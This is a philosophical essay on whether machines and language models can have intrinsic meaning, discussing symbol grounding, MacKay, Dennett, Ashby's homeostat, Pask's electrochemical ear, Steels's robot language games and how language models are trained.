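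To show that the rover's aboutness is borrowed, a defender of the view would have to identify its source. Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has content if an ideal interpreter would assign it that content. This keeps D.F.'s case within the theory, but whether the rover's aboutness is borrowed then depends on what guides the interpreter. If she assigns "charging place" to K because K tracks charging places and the rover corrects K when it fails, she is relying on facts that don't depend on her.

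### Copying hieroglyphs

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough for intrinsic meaning either. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. She is conscious and draws the signs on purpose. An Egyptologist could read the result, but the copier has no message to convey. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and goal-directedness together are not enough for intrinsic semantic content, which also requires what he calls epistemic commitment. This involves having states, such as beliefs, that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself, being sensitive to error, and responding to reasons.

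The case shows that a conscious person can produce meaningful signs on purpose without meaning anything by them. But the copier still has contentful states. She sees a bird with its head turned to the left, believes that she has four strokes left to draw, and corrects herself if she draws five. These states are about the inscription, and they can be wrong. So the experiment separates the meaning of the marks from the contents of the copier's mind, but it doesn't describe a conscious, goal-directed subject with no contentful states, which the general conclusion requires.

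A believer in phenomenal intentionality can therefore accept the story and say that the copier's experience is about shapes, not pharaohs. Searle can too, since he claims that a state must at least be able to become conscious, not that a conscious person understands whatever she writes. Krzanowski explicitly limits his claim to insufficiency and allows that it is logically possible for a sufficiently complex functional organisation to produce norms.

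His conditions help separate the question of whether the rover is sensitive to error from the question of how it relates to the words it prints. If it abandons the torch because the charge hasn't risen, it is at least crudely sensitive to error about charging places. If it also printed "the torch is useless" because an engineer had stored that sentence beside the relevant line of code, it would relate to those words as the copier does.

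### The intentional stance

In "True Believers", Dennett argues that to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To predict a chess computer's moves this way, we assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then work out what a rational agent would do. We could also predict its moves from its circuits and voltages, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance, or from its design, assuming that it works as its makers planned, but the intentional stance is usually easier.

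The strategy could easily be made to work for everything. Dennett considers a lectern that "believes" it is at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to stay there. This lets us predict that the lectern will not move, which we already knew. The stance is more useful for the rover. Someone who knows that it wants charge and that it mistakes the torch for a charging light can predict that it will cross the room towards the torch, without knowing anything about its circuits.

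Dennett thinks such predictions work because they track a real pattern. He imagines Martians who can predict everything a stockbroker does from the movements of particles. They would still miss the pattern, because they wouldn't see that many different movements of the broker's fingers and lips would have placed the same order for shares. On his view the pattern is objective, but it may be loose enough for two good interpretations to disagree in places, with no further fact about which is right.

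This is a weaker objection to the claim that the rover's states are about the lamp than it may seem. A pattern that an observer can discover need not depend on the observer. The rover, for example, kept track of the lamp when nobody was in the room.

### Attributing goals to any process at all

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the stance, inspired by Dennett's ideas but not meant to capture all of them. It represents a system only by its outward behaviour. At each step the system receives a sensor value and produces an action. A theorist knows the system's policy, π, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of sensor values and actions. The policy includes what the system would do in circumstances that never arise, so it is close to MacKay's table of conditional readiness as seen from outside.

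The theorist then imagines an environment, ε, that receives the actions and returns sensor values. At each step ε also produces a success signal or a no-success signal, which the system does not receive. Let S(π, ε) be the probability that success occurs at least once. The theorist may attribute ε to the system if

S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′.

The system does as well as anything could in the imagined environment ε. This environment represents both what the system "believes" about its surroundings and what it "wants" to happen there, and it need not resemble the real surroundings at all.

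One result is that every system has at least one permissible attribution, because an environment in which the system succeeds whatever it does always qualifies. A stricter test asks for an environment in which the system's policy is the only best one. McGregor and colleagues report that the policies that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, those that leave nothing to chance. For any such policy, one can specify an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible. A stone that stays put would therefore pass the test, since it could be described as believing that any movement would make success impossible.

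Theorists can attribute different beliefs to a system even when its goal seems obvious. Suppose a system's first step succeeds nine times in ten and leaves it in place X. Otherwise the step fails and leaves it in place Y. The system can't sense which place it is in. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. Only one success counts, and the system already has one if it is in X, so the best policy is to choose B. One theorist can say that the system is certain it is in Y, and another that it thinks it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there. Both attributions fit everything the system is ready to do.

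This is a problem for anyone who hopes to read beliefs and goals directly from a table of readiness. But the framework leaves out the system's actual environment and its internal workings, both of which MacKay's account uses. The rover has a counter that tracks the distance to a charging place and a supervisor that changes the rover's behaviour when the charge fails to rise, while the stone has nothing similar. McGregor and colleagues also say that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others, so it cannot rank the sensible attribution above the silly one.

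The framework also does not distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. This is a version of Searle's point about aspectual shape, and it limits what behaviour can determine, though the rover is so simple that describing it does not require such distinctions.

### Mice, cheese and probes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Among the measures they criticise is a behavioural one by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well we can predict its decisions if we assume it pursues a given goal as well as possible. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores low for the goal of reaching the cheese, and one that always takes the best route scores high.

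If somebody removes the cheese, every route is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues give a system a score of 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so a wandering mouse and a determined one still get the same score. The measure also cannot easily distinguish whether the mouse's goal is cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, unless the theorist defines each goal precisely in advance.

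Adding a second mouse makes the calculation much harder. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to find the best strategies can then grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This shows only that the measure is hard to compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves point out that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

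Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks made from artificial data. They then used classifiers called probes to predict, from the raw weights, which task each network had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, but concede that the result may instead reflect the probes' limitations.

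The experiment supports few conclusions about agents. A network that sorts points into two groups doesn't act, receive feedback or correct itself, so it has a goal only in a very minimal sense. The probes were also given only the networks' weights, not their activity, where other researchers have looked for signs of goal-directedness. Each network did learn its task, and someone could usually tell which task by testing it on examples from both. The probes' failure shows that a goal may be hard to read from a list of weights, just as a rover's goal would be hard to read from a list of its wires.

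The claim that a goal need not be wholly inside the system is stronger. A mouse may look for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work on mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells that track progress through a task without a separate representation of the goal. K is a state of this kind because it counts the advances still to make. None of this makes the goal depend on an observer.

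The recommended alternative is to put agents in simulated environments and look for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. This approach even seems to require objective facts. If a simulation can show that one system persists and another gives up, that difference does not depend on the observer, whatever we call it.

### Egan on content as a gloss

Egan accepts that the states in computational theories have content but doubts that their everyday content belongs to the theory proper. One of her examples is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain moves a hand to a cup by locating the hand, subtracting its position from the cup's, and converting the difference into changes in joint angles. If the hand is at (20, 10) and the cup at (50, 30), measured in centimetres, the difference is (30, 20). A sailor who knows the positions of his ship and some buried treasure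 relative to his home port can do the same subtraction to find his course.

Egan identifies the mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, which would be the same in an environment where the mechanism was useless. She treats the content "the cup is up and to the right" as a gloss that connects the mathematics with what we want to explain, which is how people pick things up. The gloss depends partly on our explanatory interests.

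The rover has a mathematical description of this sort. If brightness rises by a factor r during an advance of one metre, the inverse-square law gives a remaining distance of 1/(√r − 1) metres. The rover has to stop one metre from the lamp, so

K = 1/(√r − 1) − 1.

For a rise from 9 to 16, √r is 4/3 and K is 2. Nothing in the formula is specific to light. It would work just as well for the loudness of a hum in the open air, and a circuit that computes it would still do so in a world where light behaved differently.

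Egan is right that an engineer could use this description without deciding whether K represents a lamp, a bright light or a charging place. But to explain why the rover's battery is full, she would also need to know that light from the lamp obeys the inverse-square law and that the lamp charges the panel. Her interests may determine which of these facts she mentions, but they don't make the facts true. If calling K's content a "gloss" means only that the mathematics leaves such facts out, the content can still be intrinsic. Calling it a gloss would rule that out only if the choice between "bright light" and "charging place" were always up to the engineer. If a rover leaves lights that don't charge it, that behavior is a reason to choose "charging place", whatever her interests are.

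### MacKay's complementary descriptions

MacKay had addressed the relation between these kinds of description in 1962, in "The Use of Behavioural Language to Refer to Mechanical Processes". MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, reused an image from that paper. One side of a long blackboard holds the "I-story", a list of statements such as "I believe that the cat is outside", which the person would be lying to deny. The other side holds the "brain-story", which describes patterns of activity in nerve cells. Brain scientists assume that something in the brain-story corresponds to each fact in the I-story, though several brain states may go with one experience. Barclay (1991), in *Donald MacKay and Semi-materialism*, discusses a passage in which MacKay says that experience cannot change without some change in the lower-level story, but that the lower-level story can change without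 a change in experience.

MacKay called such descriptions complementary. They refer to the same situation, and each may be complete in its own terms, but they make different claims because their concepts only make sense from different standpoints. His favourite illustration was an electric advertising sign. An electrician can account for every bulb and wire without mentioning the advertisement, but this doesn't show that there is no advertisement, or that the advertisement is an extra component among the bulbs. Likewise, a complete wiring diagram of the rover doesn't show that the rover has no goals, and its goals aren't a component missing from the diagram.

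*Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman, 2004) records an exchange from 1956–57 in which a critic, Alexander, argued that MacKay's complementary descriptions must also be alternatives. An alternative description is one we can choose not to use. If talk of the rover's goals were optional in this way, MacKay's view would be hard to distinguish from Dennett's.

The sign is also an awkward example, since its message depends on people who can read. A human's I-story has a witness, the person whose story it is. The rover has no I-story, so nobody can testify that the second column is more than our way of talking. Complementarity therefore removes an objection to saying that the rover represents something but gives no positive reason to say so. That reason has to come from how K follows the charging place and how the rover treats its failures.

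### What MacKay granted to machines

MacKay objected to saying that a brain or a computer thinks, just as he objected to saying that nerve cells are in love. He thought it better to ask whether an artificial system could embody a conscious agent's mental activity, as a human brain does.

MacKay did not think that a program could achieve this just by following rules for conversation. He compared such a program to Bloggs, a secret agent with a family and a hatred of classical music, who lives under cover as Joe, a music-loving bachelor. We may come to know Joe quite well, but the only person there is Bloggs. MacKay calls Joe a contrived personality, using the word that he put in the title of his commentary on Sayre a year later. When a machine plays a part entirely by following rules, a satisfying conversation with it gives us no grounds to believe that anybody is there, just as children's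 meetings with Santa Claus in a toy shop do not prove that he exists.

The comparison is imperfect. We know that Joe isn't a second person partly because we know that Bloggs is producing his behaviour, and nobody is producing the machine's behaviour in that way. But this difference doesn't undermine MacKay's claim, which is only that the performance gives us no reason to believe in a conscious agent.

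MacKay contrasted following rules with making physical experiments. A slide rule gives the answer to a multiplication by how its parts line up when somebody moves them, not by looking the answer up. He thought that nervous systems also work partly by experiment, and that a machine that suitably combined both methods could in principle pass any test for mindlike behaviour that anyone could specify. This doesn't obviously favour analogue hardware, since a rover built entirely from digital chips still makes an experiment when it drives to a light to find out whether its battery will charge.

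MacKay also described an automaton whose supervisory level represents its surroundings, its priorities and its own way of evaluating things. Such a machine could show many of the features we take as evidence of self-consciousness. He did not infer that it would be conscious, but suggested that people may need a working system of this kind to have conscious experience. He noted that damage to small structures deep in the brain can cause unconsciousness, while people can lose large areas of the cortex and stay awake.

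In 1985 he dismissed as nonsense the claims that existing robots were conscious. Yet he saw no technical reason to deny, or to assert, that an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person. The fact that its makers used rules to build it would not exclude this, since genes also guide the construction of brains. He could thus accept that an automaton had internal representations while leaving open whether it was conscious, a position that Searle's principle does not permit.

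For MacKay, understanding language was a further question. The title of his paper "In What Sense Can a Computer 'Understand'?", published in 1989 after his death, fits the distinction he drew in 1964 between responding to words as signs of something and taking them as words. He describes dialogue as a still more demanding relation, in which each party tries to represent the other's goals and standards and is open to being changed by what the other says. A complete description of one party would have to include its picture of the other, and that picture depends on what the other is thinking. So nobody could give the two of them a complete forecast of their conversation that would be true whatever they thought of it.

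## Robots and devices built to ground their own states

MacKay's automaton with a supervisory level existed only on paper. Since the 1940s, engineers have been building simpler machines that adjust their own states, and some have claimed that their machines produced meanings without help. The philosophers of information Taddeo and Floridi put such claims to their strictest test in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), which reviewed eight attempts to ground a machine's symbols and rejected them all.

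### A test that forbids any supply of meaning

Their test is the zero semantical commitment condition, which has three parts:

- The machine must not start with any meanings already installed.
- Nobody who already understands the meanings may supply them from outside.
- The machine may have capacities of its own, such as sensors, memory and learning procedures, provided that these carry no meanings.

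Taddeo and Floridi accept that a machine may fail this test and still work well. They want to know whether it could develop meanings from scratch, and they count many things as help. One example is PERC, an imaginary camera-equipped robot that is supposed to form the category "quadruped animal". If people train its neural network on labelled pictures, they have supplied the category. If the network looks for patterns without labels, its designers have still built in biases and feature detectors, and somebody has to check whether the resulting groups make sense.

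A robot that plots its distance from nearby objects against time can sort its encounters without labels, because chasing something and escaping from it produce curves of different shapes. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer supplied the coordinate system and the plotting conventions. In their view, learning from reward also fails because the programmer decides what to reward, and artificial evolution fails because the programmer writes the fitness formula.

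The rover also fails the condition, since an engineer arranged for a rise in charge to strengthen connections. A newborn animal might fail it too. Müller (2015) points out in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that meaning presumably developed over many generations of a species, which the condition seems to rule out because each generation inherits something from the last.

Müller also argues that Taddeo and Floridi's solution fails to meet their own condition. In their theory, a symbol's first meaning is an internal state of the machine that goes with an action it performs. Their example is a simple device that follows walls. They say it has no goal, built in or supplied, yet they credit it with the beginnings of meaning, which they deny to sunflowers that turn towards the sun. Müller replies that without a goal, nothing the device does is better or worse than anything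 else, so it is no different from the sunflower. If it does have a goal, it breaks their condition.

This is a good objection. The wall-follower needs some standard by which it can go wrong, and the condition rules out every possible source of one.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, had already argued that no purely computational mind could satisfy a ban on built-in meanings. If it computes over meaningful symbols, the meanings were there from the start. If it computes over meaningless ones, it has no processes that are about anything, and he thinks grounding requires such processes. That requirement is doubtful, because the rover's trial-and-error learning connected brightness with distance by adding 1 to a number whenever the charge rose, which requires no prior grasp of lamps or distances.

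A survey of the field, *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), calls the grounding problem ill-posed because the problem takes physical symbol systems as its starting point. This objection has some force against anyone who starts with symbols unconnected to the world and asks how to connect them, but less against the question of whether a particular robot's state is about a door, because that question arises however the robot acquired the state.

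The condition would be more useful if it separated the kinds of help a machine can get. People may supply:

- the sensors, which the condition allows;
- the categories into which the machine sorts what it senses;
- the goal, or the measure of success;
- the reading of the result, when only a person makes any use of the machine's final state.

Taddeo and Floridi treat giving an agent a goal as giving it a meaning. But Müller notes that plants have goals, and therefore norms, without any semantics. If he is right, a designer can install a goal without installing a meaning, though installing the category "quadruped animal" comes much closer to installing one.

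### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, completed his homeostat in 1948. It had four identical units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side. The position of each magnet determined the current its unit sent to the other three, and the currents from those units moved the magnet. Ashby wanted all four magnets to settle near the centre, much as a healthy body keeps its temperature near 37°C.

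If a magnet swung too far, a relay moved that unit's switch to the next of 25 positions. Each position set the strength and direction of the incoming currents to values from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnet stayed within its limits. Four such switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

A simplified version with two units shows what the search has to find. Let x and y be the deflections of the two magnets, and suppose that

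dx/dt = −x + ay and dy/dt = −y + bx.

Each magnet tends to return to the centre, but the other magnet also pushes it. The pair settles if ab, the product of the two connection strengths, is less than 1. With a = 2 and b = −1, ab is −2 and both magnets come to rest. If somebody reverses the second connection, b becomes 1 and ab becomes 2, so any small disturbance grows until a magnet passes its limit. The first unit's switch then changes a to other values, and a value such as 0.5 makes the pair stable again.

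Ashby reversed connections in the real homeostat and fastened two of its magnets together so they had to move as one. The machine usually found a setting that restored its stability. He called this ability ultrastability, and engineers admired it because he had not planned a response to each disturbance.

Unlike the drinks machine, the homeostat responded to its own failures. But it did not store settings that had worked, so if Ashby restored the original connections, it might have to search again. A switch position that suited the current wiring was therefore more like the rower's callus than like one of MacKay's organisers. Ashby also supplied the coils, the limits and the only distinction the machine could make, which was whether a magnet was inside its limits. Any claim that a magnet's position stood for body temperature was a person's interpretation.

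### Pask's electrochemical ear

The homeostat could change how it responded to its inputs, but it could not acquire a new kind of input. In the 1950s the English cybernetician Gordon Pask looked for a material that could. His collaborator Stafford Beer, who ran a cybernetics group for a steel company, first tried living things, according to *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008). Beer fed iron filings to water fleas so that he could influence the fleas with electromagnets, but too many filings stayed in the water. He also shone a light into tanks of pond life, but the organisms' responses were too ambiguous to control anything.

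Pask used a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes in it. When he passed a current between the electrodes, threads of iron grew along the paths where most current flowed. A thread conducts better than the solution, so more current flows through it, while a thread that carries none tends to dissolve. Because Pask limited the total current, more current through one thread left less for the others.

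The dish had a simple kind of memory. When Pask redistributed the current, a new network slowly replaced the old one. If he then restored the first distribution, something like the first network grew back. The longer a network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it returned. The threads also grew over barriers. When Pask and Beer cut pieces out of the threads, the gap moved from one electrode towards the other until it disappeared.

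One night in 1956 or 1957, Beer and Pask tried rewarding the network with extra current when it responded to sound, though nothing in the dish had prepared it to do so. Beer recalled hanging a microphone out of an upstairs window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, while Pask watched the dish and announced that it was growing an ear. Pask later reported that a network had learned to respond to a vibration of 50 cycles per second and then, with more training, to distinguish it from one of 100. He also reported networks that were sensitive to magnetism and to acidity.

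Cariani (1998) explains that a device's sensors determine which distinctions it can draw in its surroundings, so learning that leaves the sensors unchanged can only rearrange those distinctions. A machine with three sensors that each read 0 or 1 can distinguish 2³ = 8 situations, and it could learn any of 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting them into two groups. But it could not learn to separate two situations that give the same three readings. Adding a fourth such sensor would raise the number of situations it can distinguish to 16. Cariani holds that a device gains "epistemic autonomy" to the extent that it can choose its own basic features.

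The rover, for instance, cannot learn to find the lamp by its hum because it has no sound sensor, though Pask's dish might have been able to.

The evidence is much weaker than the idea. Beer could not remember exactly how they had delivered the reward, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. If the microphone's electrical signal went into the dish, the microphone was the ear, and the threads learned only to respond to a pattern of current. Bird and Di Paolo say that vibration can affect the threads directly, which would support Pask's description, but this is hard to confirm without details of the set-up.

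Even on the most favourable account, Pask chose the two tones and chose to reward sound, and only he and Beer interpreted the response. But responding to sound brought the threads the current that kept them from dissolving, so their survival depended on success, whereas the rover's metal does not need charge to survive. Even so, the threads' response could have been about several things, including vibration in the dish, traffic, or extra current.

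Later work on evolved circuits provides a better-documented case. Adrian Thompson used artificial selection to design a circuit that could tell a signal of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, without the clocks and timing parts an engineer would have used. Paul Layzell then built a reconfigurable board for similar experiments. In one, he and Jon Bird tried to evolve a circuit that would oscillate by itself, but selection produced one that picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead. Nobody had supplied an aerial, so the circuit had in effect made one from the board's wiring, and the result satisfied the experiment's measure of success.

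### MacKay and Ainsworth's electrolytic growth

MacKay worked on growing metal as well. In 1963 he and W. A. Ainsworth gave a paper in Karlsruhe called "Electrolytic growth processes with applications to self-adjusting automata", which appeared the following year. The physics makes the connection between growth and self-adjustment clear. When a current passes through a solution of a metal's salt, the mass of metal it deposits is

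m = QM/(zF),

where Q is the total charge that has passed, M is the mass of one mole of the metal, z is the number of electrons each ion takes up, and F is a constant, 96,485 coulombs per mole. A current of one thousandth of an ampere carries 3.6 coulombs in an hour, and in a copper solution it deposits about 1.2 milligrams.

The size of the deposit therefore reflects the total current so far, and reversing the current removes some of the deposit. The rover's weights need both properties. MacKay's 1950 organism required many adjustable probabilities, and a thickening thread could store one of them without anyone setting it by hand.

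What the stored weight in a component like this is about depends on what drives the current and what the connection then controls, not on the component itself. The same thread could record successful searches for a lamp in one machine and a pump's running hours in another.

### Steels's language games

Luc Steels, who led research groups in Brussels and Paris, made the most confident claim about grounding in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). He does not base this claim on robots that merely use words correctly. He notes that Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey an order to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid, but its designers had worked out by hand how it should recognise a pyramid and what counted as big. More recent robots learned words from examples, but people had selected the examples and the words came from a human language.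 Steels concludes that in both cases the meanings came from people.

His own experiments leave out the human teacher. In the colour guessing game, two humanoid robots, about 60 centimetres tall and equipped with cameras, microphones and touch sensors, walk up to a table of coloured samples. One robot, the speaker, picks a sample, finds a colour category that fits only that sample, and says a word for that category. The other robot, the hearer, works out which sample the word fits and points to it. The game succeeds if the speaker confirms that this is the sample it picked.

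The robots start with no colour categories. Suppose a robot measures hue on a scale from 0 to 100 and has formed one category, centred on 50, that covers 35 to 65. The samples on the table are at 20, 45 and 60, and the speaker has picked the one at 45. The robot's category covers both 45 and 60, so it can't single out the right sample. The robot adds a new category centred on 45 and gradually tightens the boundaries until 60 falls outside.

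The robots also start with no words. A speaker that needs a word makes one from random syllables, such as "wabado", and the hearer has to learn its meaning from the outcome of the game. After a successful game, both robots raise the score of the link between the word and the category and lower the scores of competing links. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used. Successful words are therefore used more often, which makes them more successful.

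Steels reports results for 20 agents, which took turns in the same robot bodies because the researchers loaded each agent's state into a robot before a game. As the agents played more games, they distinguished the chosen sample more often and completed the whole game successfully more often, ending with almost total success. Their colour categories also became more alike. Agents that practised telling colours apart without talking also learned to do so, but their categories differed much more from one agent to another.

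If there are four samples on the table, guessing would succeed one time in four, so the agents' success rate is good evidence that the words had come to guide their pointing. Nobody had written a dictionary for the agents. Even a person who built the table or chose the samples would have to study the agents to learn what "wabado" picked out.

The researchers still wrote the script for the game, chose the type of classifier and decided which samples to show. If every sample is a shade of blue, the robots develop fine distinctions among blues. Most importantly, the researchers decided that success in the game mattered. When Steels presented the work, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gained by aligning their words. Steels answered that otherwise their communication would fail. That is true, but it leaves open what they gain by communicating.

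Müller makes the same point by asking, "'success' to whom?" He grants that the robots partly model the function of language, but adds that a model of lactation produces no milk. The comparison is a weaker objection than it sounds, because when one of Steels's robots says "wabado", the other actually points at a sample. If the function of a word is to direct somebody's attention to something, the robots' words performed that function.

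Taddeo and Floridi criticise a closely related game in which Paul Vogt's robots developed shared names for things they saw. They compare adding players to such a game to giving a Chinese dictionary to several people who know no Chinese. The analogy fits poorly because the robots have cameras pointed at the things they name. A better criticism is that Vogt assumes what the game needs to show. Taddeo and Floridi quote him as saying he will assume that robots use their symbols meaningfully once they can construct them.

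Steels's robots do have an internal standard, since a failed game changes what they will say next. It is much less clear what their colour categories represent, because colour matters to these robots only for telling samples apart during a game. If a robot could recharge at red lamps but not at blue ones, it would have further reasons to keep its categories accurate, and its word for red would guide more of its actions. Steels seems to have shown that machines can develop and share categories that nobody gave them, but it is an overstatement to say that this solved the whole problem.

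Müller distinguishes the easy problem of explaining and reproducing what meaning enables a system to do from the hard problem of explaining how physics gives rise to meaning, which he thinks involves the experience of understanding. He recommends working on the easy problem, and by his division Steels made real progress on it. But we do not need a theory of experience to determine whether the robots' categories are about colours, and better behaviour alone would not settle the question.

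### Randall Beer's evolved agent

Steels could look inside a robot and find a category with a word attached, but the agent studied by Randall Beer, an American researcher unrelated to Pask's collaborator of the same surname, contained nothing like that. "The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent" (2003) describes a simulated agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it. The agent has seven distance sensors and a network of 14 artificial nerve cells. Artificial evolution favoured networks that made the agent catch circles and avoid diamonds.

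The best agent became very good at this. It first centred itself under the falling object, then scanned it by moving back and forth beneath it, and finally either stayed or moved away. The scanning mattered because the view from one position gave the agent too little information.

Beer then turned circles into diamonds and diamonds into circles partway through the fall. The agent responded to the new shape if the switch came early and to the original shape if it came late. For switches in between, the result depended on the details, so Beer could find no single instant at which the agent decided. He explained its choice by how the network, body and object affected one another over time, and did not identify one internal state that stood for "circle".

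The agent may still represent something. The rover's counter K was a convenient vehicle because an engineer could measure it separately, but MacKay's account does not require vehicles to be separately measurable. A pattern of activity in several cells, together with the agent's present position, could make the agent ready to stay under circles and move away from diamonds.

A bigger difficulty is that the agent can't detect its own mistakes. Beer's fitness measure counted a caught diamond as a failure, and over many generations selection removed agents that caught them. Once evolution stopped, the surviving agent's connections were fixed. If it caught a diamond, nothing in it registered the failure, and it would do the same thing next time. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, its selection history might still make the catch an error. On MacKay's, this agent has less claim to meaning of its own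 than the rover that gives up on the torch.

### Moisl's attractors

The states in these devices concern tones, colours and shapes. Moisl is interested in how a physical system could have the meaning of a sentence without an observer to supply it.

Moisl has proposed that a sentence's intrinsic meaning can be a point attractor in a dynamical system. A dynamical system changes its state step by step according to a fixed rule. A point attractor is a state that the system approaches from anywhere nearby and then stays in, as a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. His model is a set of connected neural networks with feedback. Words arrive one after another, and the whole sequence determines which attractor the system reaches.

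A system with a single number, x, is enough to show how this could depend on word order. Suppose that at each step

x → tanh(2x + u),

where u is the input and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, the system has two point attractors, at about 0.96 and −0.96. Let one word contribute an input of 1 and another an input of −1, and start with x at 0.

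| Order of the two words | x after the first | x after the second | Where x settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then −1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| −1, then 1 | −0.76 | −0.48 | −0.96 |

The same two words lead to different final states when their order changes, as they must for the system to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The system reaches those states without looking up meanings in a table or building a tree of phrases.

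An attractor is independent of observers in the sense that the system settles at 0.96 whether or not anybody is watching. The marble also comes to rest without an observer, but nobody thinks its resting place means anything. If only words go into Moisl's system, someone could swap the interpretations of the two attractors and the equations would fit equally well, as with the car-park program.

The attractors therefore need some connection with what the sentences are about. Moisl traces a long tradition in which concepts get their meaning from the environment that causes them. Aristotle compared perception to wax taking on the design of a signet ring but not its gold. A system that reached the same attractor on hearing "the lamp is on the left" and on seeing the lamp there would be a much better candidate than one that only received words. It would be better still if reaching that attractor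 made the system turn left, and if finding the lamp missing could move it out of that state.

### Steering a robot arm from inside

Engineers can now look for such connections in robots that do useful work. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. OpenVLA and π0, two widely studied examples, began as networks trained on text and pictures and were then trained further on recordings of robots performing tasks, often under human control.

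In 2025 Bear Häon, Kaylene Stocking, Ian Chuang and Claire Tomlin examined both models in "Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models". They matched patterns of activity inside each network to the words most closely associated with them. Some patterns matched words for speed or direction of movement. Changing the activity of these patterns while the model was controlling a robot altered how the robot moved, without further training, both in simulated household tasks and in tests with a real industrial arm.

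Changing a pattern changed the movement, so the pattern helps to control the arm and is not just a by-product of the arm moving fast. The pattern also links a word to a movement inside one network. Shakey's designers had to make this kind of link by hand, and Moisl's equations do not specify it.

The steering experiments show what the pattern does to the arm, but they leave open whether it is more like a report of the arm's speed or a command. They therefore don't establish that the pattern is about speed in the way that K was about the distance to a charging place. K went up when a cleaner pushed the rover back, so it tracked something in the world. To show that a pattern inside OpenVLA does the same, a researcher would have to slow the arm down from outside, perhaps by hanging a weight on it, and see whether the pattern changed and whether the model then compensated.

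The categories in these models also depend heavily on people. The network learned the word "fast" from human text, not from a hand-written rule, and it learned to move from human demonstrations.

### Who supplied what

The table compares the devices on the four kinds of help. "Device" means that the machine itself developed the item or used the result.

| Device | Sensors | Categories | Goal | Reading of the result |
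|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby's homeostat | person | person | person | person |
| Pask's dish | device, if his report is right | person, who chose the tones | person | person |
| The evolved radio | device | none | person | person |
| A deposit such as MacKay and Ainsworth studied | from the machine around it | from the machine around it | from the machine around it | from the machine around it |
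| Steels's robots | person | device | person | device, when the hearer points |
| Randall Beer's agent | person | person, through the measure of fitness | person | device, when it moves |
| Moisl's attractor model | person | person, through the choice of sentences | none | person |
| OpenVLA and π0 | person | mostly people, through text and demonstrations | person | device, when the arm moves |

No device on the list developed its own goal. Every machine that has a goal therefore fails Taddeo and Floridi's condition for the same reason, although Steels's robots are plainly more independent of their makers than the homeostat is. If a designer can install a goal without supplying meaning, as the sheepdog case suggests, the other columns matter more. Steels's robots do best in those columns, while the devices that grew their own sensors relied on people to use the results. Nobody seems to have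 built a machine that finds a new way to sense its surroundings, uses it to form categories and acts on them.

The four items also omit a requirement of MacKay's account, that a device change its own settings when they fail. The homeostat did this, even though it has "person" in every column. Beer's agent acts on much finer distinctions than the homeostat could draw, but it doesn't adjust itself after an error, so it would keep catching the same diamond.

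## What language models and agents show

Like Randall Beer's evolved agent, a language model in everyday use has fixed connections. Engineers adjust its weights during training and then freeze them, so a wrong answer does not change the network. But the model's output becomes part of its next input, and if engineers connect it to other software, the results of its actions do too. The same frozen network can therefore be part of very different feedback loops, depending on the software it is connected to.

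### A model that only predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which in this field are words or pieces of words. They are tokens in the philosophical sense too, since the network handles them by form alone. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises these through a stack of layers. From the last layer it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, engineers run the network through a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and use gradient descent to reduce the error

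L = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "The last bus leaves at ten". If the model gives "ten" a probability of 1/8, the error is 3 bits. A change of weights that raises the probability to 1/2 cuts the error to 1 bit.

During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The error depends only on how well the prediction matches the text, not on the things the text describes. If a text says that a bus leaves at ten when it actually leaves at eleven, "ten" is still the correct prediction. After training, the model adds each prediction to the text and continues from there, and nothing checks its predictions.

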